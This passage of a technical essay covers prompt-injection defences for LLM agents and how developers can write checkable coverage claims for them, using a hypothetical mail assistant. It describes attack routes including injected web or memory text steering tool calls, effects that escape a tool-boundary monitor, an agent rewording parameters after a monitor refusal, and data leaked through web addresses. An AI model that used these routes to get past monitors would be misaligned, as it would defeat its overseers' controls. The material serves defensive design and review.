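| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

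Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected basic agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The rest came mostly from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. Using OpenAI's o1 instead raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current models would probably lose less.

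CaMeL, a related system, derives the order of tool calls from the user's request and tracks the data that flows into each call. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare 11 defences against four properties. They judge that CaMeL fully ensures that injected text cannot choose the agent's actions and that data reaches only permitted places. It does not ensure that tools do only what their descriptions state, or that the agent's judgement is free of manipulation. For example, a paper containing praise for itself could still get a better score from a reviewing agent without causing any forbidden tool call.

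PACE seems to reduce task completion much less. It checks each call's effects against what the user authorised, and traces whether untrusted or protected data could have influenced the call. On eight benchmarks and three families of models, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. However, the version that Li and colleagues tested can restore a call after the path check has proposed blocking it. Their full guarantee applies to a stricter version that they did not test. That guarantee covers only the paths and effects that the developer has described to the system, so the developer still has to make that description complete.

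### Effects after the checkpoint

A monitor at the tool boundary can approve a call without detecting all of its effects, because a command can start another program and a remote service can act after the call has ended. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor called AGATE for three agent harnesses. In one deployment, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the monitoring system recorded no event for it.

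The mail assistant has the same problem if the user's mailbox contains a forwarding rule. The monitor approves an email to Dana, and the mail server sends a copy elsewhere. The developer's claim should therefore cover only the addresses that the harness gives to the mail server, not everyone who receives the message. To claim more, the developer would need controls on the mail server. For an agent that runs commands, a sandbox would have to limit what those commands can start or contact.

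AGATE matches text, looking for fragments of previously read content in the agent's outgoing calls. In one test, it refused a call because of such a match, but the agent then rewrote the parameters, and its next request reached a simulated tool for permanently deleting mail. FIDES follows labels instead and would not lose track of data this way, because text that a model writes after reading untrusted data stays labeled untrusted however the model words it.

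Matching text also caused false alarms. AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, usually because the agent legitimately reused what it had read. An operator who sees many refusals may loosen the rules, and the developer's claim would then no longer apply to the system in use.

### A trusted preference and a permitted setting

Labels work well against a hostile note in memory if the harness stores the label with the note. *SPA* (2026) extends information flow control to agents that keep data between requests. Its planner produces a complete plan before any tool runs. Stored items keep their confidentiality and integrity labels, and the planner does not see their contents again.

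In the mail assistant, a note based on a stranger's web page would still be labelled "untrusted" a week later, and so would any entry that the nightly summariser built from it. The harness would load the note into a variable, so its text could go in the body of an email but could not determine the recipient.

The checks can miss tool drift caused by a preference that the user really did state. For example, a note that the user hates queues might lead the agent to change the attachment scan from "full" to "quick". Every check passes, because the note is trusted and "quick" is a permitted value.

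AGATE holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until an operator approves them, but an operator would have no reason to reject this note. Qu and colleagues come closer with their definition of judgement integrity. For a request $q$, untrusted data $d$ and any irrelevant addition $\delta$, the agent's decision $J$ must stay the same:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

Their condition covers untrusted data, so it doesn't apply to the note about queues, which is trusted. The developer could apply the same condition to memory. If $s(q,m)$ is the scan setting for request $q$ with memory $m$, the condition would be $s(q,m) = s(q,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no memory. The developer can't feasibly test this for every note and request, but can design the harness so that it must hold.

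The simplest way is to fix the setting. If the harness always uses "full", no note can change it. A user in a hurry then has to wait for every scan, unless the harness also accepts an explicit instruction in the current request.

Separate contexts are more flexible. One call to the model receives the request and the tool descriptions, and selects the recipient and the scan setting. Another receives the memory and writes the message. The proof about web pages then applies to memory too, because the first call's input is the same whatever the memory contains. The two contexts must stay separate for the whole conversation, because an earlier answer shaped by the user's preferences would otherwise carry those preferences into the first call's input.

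The assistant's memory also becomes less useful. "Send this to my accountant" works only if the first call's input identifies the accountant. The developer could supply a contact list that only the user can edit, but would need a similar solution for every other preference that should affect an action.

A third option is to allow memory in ordinary conversation and remove it before any consequential call. This keeps the assistant more useful, but somebody has to decide which calls are consequential. That list is at least finite, because it comes from the tools' definitions. An engineer can mark each parameter of the four tools as open or closed to memory, and do so again whenever a tool changes.

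The list cannot be closed this way for the body of an email. If the assistant is allowed to use memory when writing the text, a remembered preference for short answers can lead it to omit a warning that Dana needed, and no rule about recipients or settings will prevent that. The developer could also keep memory out of the body, but then the assistant couldn't follow its user's writing preferences.

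## Writing a coverage claim and judging someone else's

A developer who has hard-coded the mail assistant's scan setting can make a strong claim about that setting, but only a weak one about the body of an email. A buyer who reads "protected against prompt injection" can't tell which claim the developer is making. Safety engineers have a standard way to write claims that an outsider can check.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

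An assurance case is a claim about a system, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why the makers of critical systems need more than test results. An airliner's critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify airliners because the developers have other reasons to expect very few faults, and an assurance case sets out those reasons so that others can check them.

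Many arguments split a claim into parts. Suppose the mail assistant's developer claims that the harness labels all text from strangers as untrusted, and shows this for incoming mail, web pages and delivery errors. These three parts prove the whole claim only if strangers have no other way to get text into the context. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim. Here the side-claim is false, because the harness also loads the subject lines of new emails at startup.

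A defeater is a doubt about some part of the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. A defeater challenges the side-claim that these are the only things to consider, because the light could work today and fail soon afterwards. The main claim then counts as unsupported, although nobody has shown it to be false. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED removes one worry, but the switch or the wiring could still fail, so the electrician has to extend the argument to cover future failures. A case stays open until its developers have refuted each defeater, changed the case to deal with it, or accepted it as a residual risk.

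### Two ways to handle a missing hazard

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case around doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), hold that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons to doubt it. They describe three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a calendar invitation that enters the mail assistant's context without a label.
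- An undermining defeater questions the evidence. For example, the engineers may have tested last month's version.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions whether the conclusion follows from it. "The list of sources is incomplete" belongs here.

Their own example is the argument that if the team designing a medical device's keypad has dealt with every design error it identified, the design will not cause entry errors. The undercutting defeater is that the team may not have identified every error.

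Goodenough and colleagues score confidence as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts raised and i the number eliminated. The score can favour a careless team, because a team that raises only three doubts and eliminates them all scores 3 out of 3, while a team that does much better work, raising twelve and eliminating nine, scores 9 out of 12. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, acknowledge that listing doubts raises another question, "Have all doubts been identified?" They answer it with a further argument, for instance that experienced people used a systematic method, and they report any remaining doubt to the people who rely on the case.

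Assurance 2.0, the approach Bloomfield and Rushby use, puts this doubt in the side-claim. When a case argues hazard by hazard, the side-claim is that the analysts have identified every hazard and that the case covers them individually and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to AI and treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In practice, a team can do this only for the defeaters it has thought of.

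Using a good method diligently is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The experienced HAZOP team at the fertilizer plant missed a requirement that could have helped prevent a fire. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the approach, called for a systematic search for defeaters, partly because existing cases had not worked well for machine learning and security. A developer can strengthen either kind of case by adding an estimate of the search's recall.

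### A model claim for the mail assistant

The claim below uses invented figures and describes the simple version of the assistant, which has one memory file. The assistant's eight context sources are the built-in instructions, the tool descriptions, the memory file, the newest subject lines, the user's messages, mail, web pages and delivery errors.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object | The attached list names every context source of the mail assistant, meaning every place from which its harness can load text into the model's context. There are eight. |
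| Harness and configuration | Version 3.2, with four built-in tools and one memory file. Users cannot add tools or skills. The user approves the exact recipient and text of every email. The harness always scans attachments in full. |
| Model | Version 5.1, with automatic updates turned off. |
| Adversary | Anyone who can email the user, write on a web page that the assistant reads, or run a mail server that returns errors. We assume that the user, the model's provider, our own staff and the suppliers of our software packages are honest. |
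| Outside the claim | What each source might contain, the paths from a source to an action, the ways data can leave, and any text that the provider adds on its own servers. |
| Methods | One engineer traced the request to the model backwards through the code. Another matched every passage in 400 recorded requests to a source. They planted a random string in each source and found all eight strings in the requests. They also compared the list with two threat taxonomies. |
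| Estimated omissions | A colleague hid ten harmless sources in a copy of the harness, and the engineers' search found all ten. At 95% confidence, the search finds at least 74% of such sources, so up to about three real ones could be missing. |
| Cross-layer tests | We tested 40 saved notes with six requests each, five times per combination, and compared the results with runs without the note. Three true preferences changed the attachment scan to "quick", so we fixed that setting in code. No note changed a recipient. We did not test pairs of notes, and we cannot measure the model's activations. |
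| End of validity | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the harness, a tool, a tool description or the model changes, if the memory file exceeds 200 notes, or if anyone finds an unlisted source. |

The 74% comes from asking how poor the search could be and still find all ten planted sources. If it finds each one independently with probability $r$, then

$$r^{10} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.74, \qquad \frac{8}{0.74} \approx 10.8.$$

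At this low detection rate, a search would have found eight of about eleven real sources. The calculation is valid only if the planted sources were as hard to find as the real ones, which nobody can prove.

Whether three missing sources would be acceptable depends on what they could do. Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual risk significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and they require the team to eliminate or reduce it. The approval rule stops an unlisted source from sending mail unless the user agrees. However, the assistant can still send private data to a stranger without approval by including it in a web address it requests. A larger case that the assistant keeps the user's mail private would therefore remain incomplete until the developer restricted web requests too.

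Researchers already state the limits of their work in similar detail. Chu says the survey behind the LASM grid cannot be exhaustive and that its search would tend to miss sources such as talks at hacker conferences, vendors' security advisories, and papers that describe a threat without using the word "agent".

### "All attack surfaces were tested"

A vendor could replace the whole table with that one sentence. Almost every word in it has a defect:

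| Wording | Defect |
|---|---|
| "All" | There is no version, configuration or description to check the list against. |
| "attack surfaces" | The phrase could mean channels, paths, contents or effects. |
| "were" | Without a date, a buyer cannot tell whether the product has changed since. |
| "tested" | The vendor gives no method or number of attempts, and does not say whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defences or whether any attacks succeeded. |
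| Left out | The adversary, the model, the estimated omissions, the cross-layer tests and the events that end the claim. |

The sentence is also very hard to disprove. If an attack arrives through a delivery error, the vendor can reply that its definition of "attack surface" never included delivery errors. A reviewer can, however, refute the model claim by finding a ninth source.

### A reviewer's procedure

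The first two steps need only the written claim, while the others need some access to the product or the vendor's records.

1. Ask what the list is a list of. If it contains "memory", "prompt injection" and "data theft", it mixes a source, a technique and an effect, and nobody can say what would make it complete.
2. Change one assumption. The model claim assumes that the software packages are honest. If an adversary could tamper with the package that decodes email, the list should get longer. If a vendor's list stays the same whatever the adversary can do, the vendor probably copied it from a general taxonomy.
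3. Seed a known item. The reviewer adds a harmless source to a copy of the harness, such as a file containing the user's email signature, and asks the vendor to repeat the search without saying what to look for. A miss is immediately informative. Success proves less, because finding three out of three shows with 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 37% of such items ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$).
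4. Sample the remainder. The reviewer takes a random sample of the sources that the vendor rejected and the functions that its search passed over, and checks them by hand. CORA's rejected entries included five that belonged on its list.
5. Check what has changed since. The reviewer compares the harness, settings, tool descriptions and model with those named in the claim. Goodenough and colleagues include this doubt in their keypad example, where the reviewed design may not be the current one.

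A reviewer with little time should do the fifth step first, because seeding a harness the vendor no longer ships is pointless. A buyer without access to the code can still complete the first two steps, plant a canary if the network traffic is readable, and ask the vendor for the records needed for the other steps.

### How a claim expires

Diemert and colleagues describe an assurance case as valid for a system at a particular time. A coverage claim about an agent may stop being valid within days.

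The most obvious cause is a new tool or skill. An outside server can also rewrite the description of an approved tool. The harness can catch this by keeping a copy of the approved description, comparing it with the current one at the start of each session, and blocking the tool if they differ.

A model update doesn't change the list, but it makes the attack and memory tests out of date. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the claim should identify an exact version. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the developer needs to regularly rerun a small set of tests and look for changes in the results.

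Memory grows gradually, so the claim needs to state the largest number of notes it covers. 200 notes form 19,900 possible pairs, and 400 form 79,800. A developer who tested single notes in a nearly empty file has little evidence about how the assistant behaves after a year of use.

| Event | What to repeat | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the harness | Trace the changed code and everything that depends on it, then plant new strings | Entries that the change cannot affect |
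| Someone adds a tool or skill | List its sources, run a hazard study on it and test whether notes change its settings | Entries for the existing tools |
| A remote tool's description changes | Read the new description, then repeat the attack and memory tests that involve the tool | The list of sources, if it includes that description |
| The provider updates the model | Repeat all attack and memory tests | The list of sources |
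| Memory exceeds the tested size, or a summariser starts to merge notes | Repeat the memory tests with realistic stored notes, including some pairs | Sources unrelated to memory |
| Someone finds an unlisted source | Find out why the search missed it, then repeat the search and the recall estimate | Confirmed entries, but not the claim that the list is complete |

Ordinary use can also reveal that the tests were inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. Tests can prove insufficient without any change to the model, so a claim should have an end date as well as a list of triggers.

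### What officials and companies ask for

Official guidance recommends that organisations make several lists but rarely that they check how complete those lists are. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote guidance on agentic AI jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend threat modelling with current taxonomies such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, security controls wherever information enters or leaves, a registry of third-party components, and STPA. They acknowledge that existing frameworks may not fully capture some attacks unique to agents, and that gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation "nearly impossible". But they don't ask organisations to estimate what their own threat models have missed. The NIST publications they cite cover zero-trust architecture, secure software development and AI risk management,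 and none is specifically about agents.

Their advice on agents' identities comes closest to a completeness check. An organisation should keep a registry of its agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any agent that is not on it. The comparison can reveal agents missing from the registry, and denying access limits the harm from any that the comparison misses. A developer could apply the same rule to tools and context sources by having the harness block any that are not listed.

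Rules for auditors are still being developed. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under the voluntary White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Reuters reported that month that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know whether these auditors will have to look for omissions. Both arrangements concern large AI companies, so they probably would not cover a small firm that builds a mail assistant on somebody else's model.

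OpenAI's guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives further details. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case, and any finding that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected training.

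The guidelines also require high-recall monitoring, but only for known types of misbehaviour. The dissent report is a better check for omissions because its author can raise a hazard missing from the case. However, the guidelines apply to training, so they would not require anyone to check a mail assistant's list of context sources. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers later stages, with close monitoring during internal use and protections against misuse after release.

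OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a claim to have covered such risks should name the framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These triggers resemble those for the mail assistant, but six months between reviews is a long time for an agent whose tools can change overnight.

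### False confidence

A formal claim can make people stop looking for problems. Diemert and colleagues cite the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. The investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". A vendor whose assistant has had no known incidents could easily make the same assumption and fill in the model claim as paperwork.

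Putting numbers on confidence can make this worse. One way to estimate confidence in a whole case is to multiply the confidence in its parts. If the developer is 98% sure of the evidence for each of the eight sources, the result is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. If the developer forgets the subject lines, the result rises to $0.98^7$, or about 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect themselves and reply that removing a necessary part leaves a gap in the argument, which the logical check should expose. They add that the values mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing arguments. But the logical check will not expose the gap if the developer wrongly asserts, as the side-claim, that there are only seven sources.

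The better reply to the objection is that vague claims also create false confidence and are harder to correct. A critic can attack specific parts of the model claim, such as the figure of 74% or the decision not to test pairs of notes, but this helps only if somebody does. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing doubts is not enough to overcome confirmation bias, and the developer's own staff are the most likely to have it. Buyers should therefore ask who outside the developer's team has tried to find a missing source, how long they spent and what they found. If nobody has tried, the claim can still be a useful description of the product, but the buyer has only the developer's word that the list is complete.
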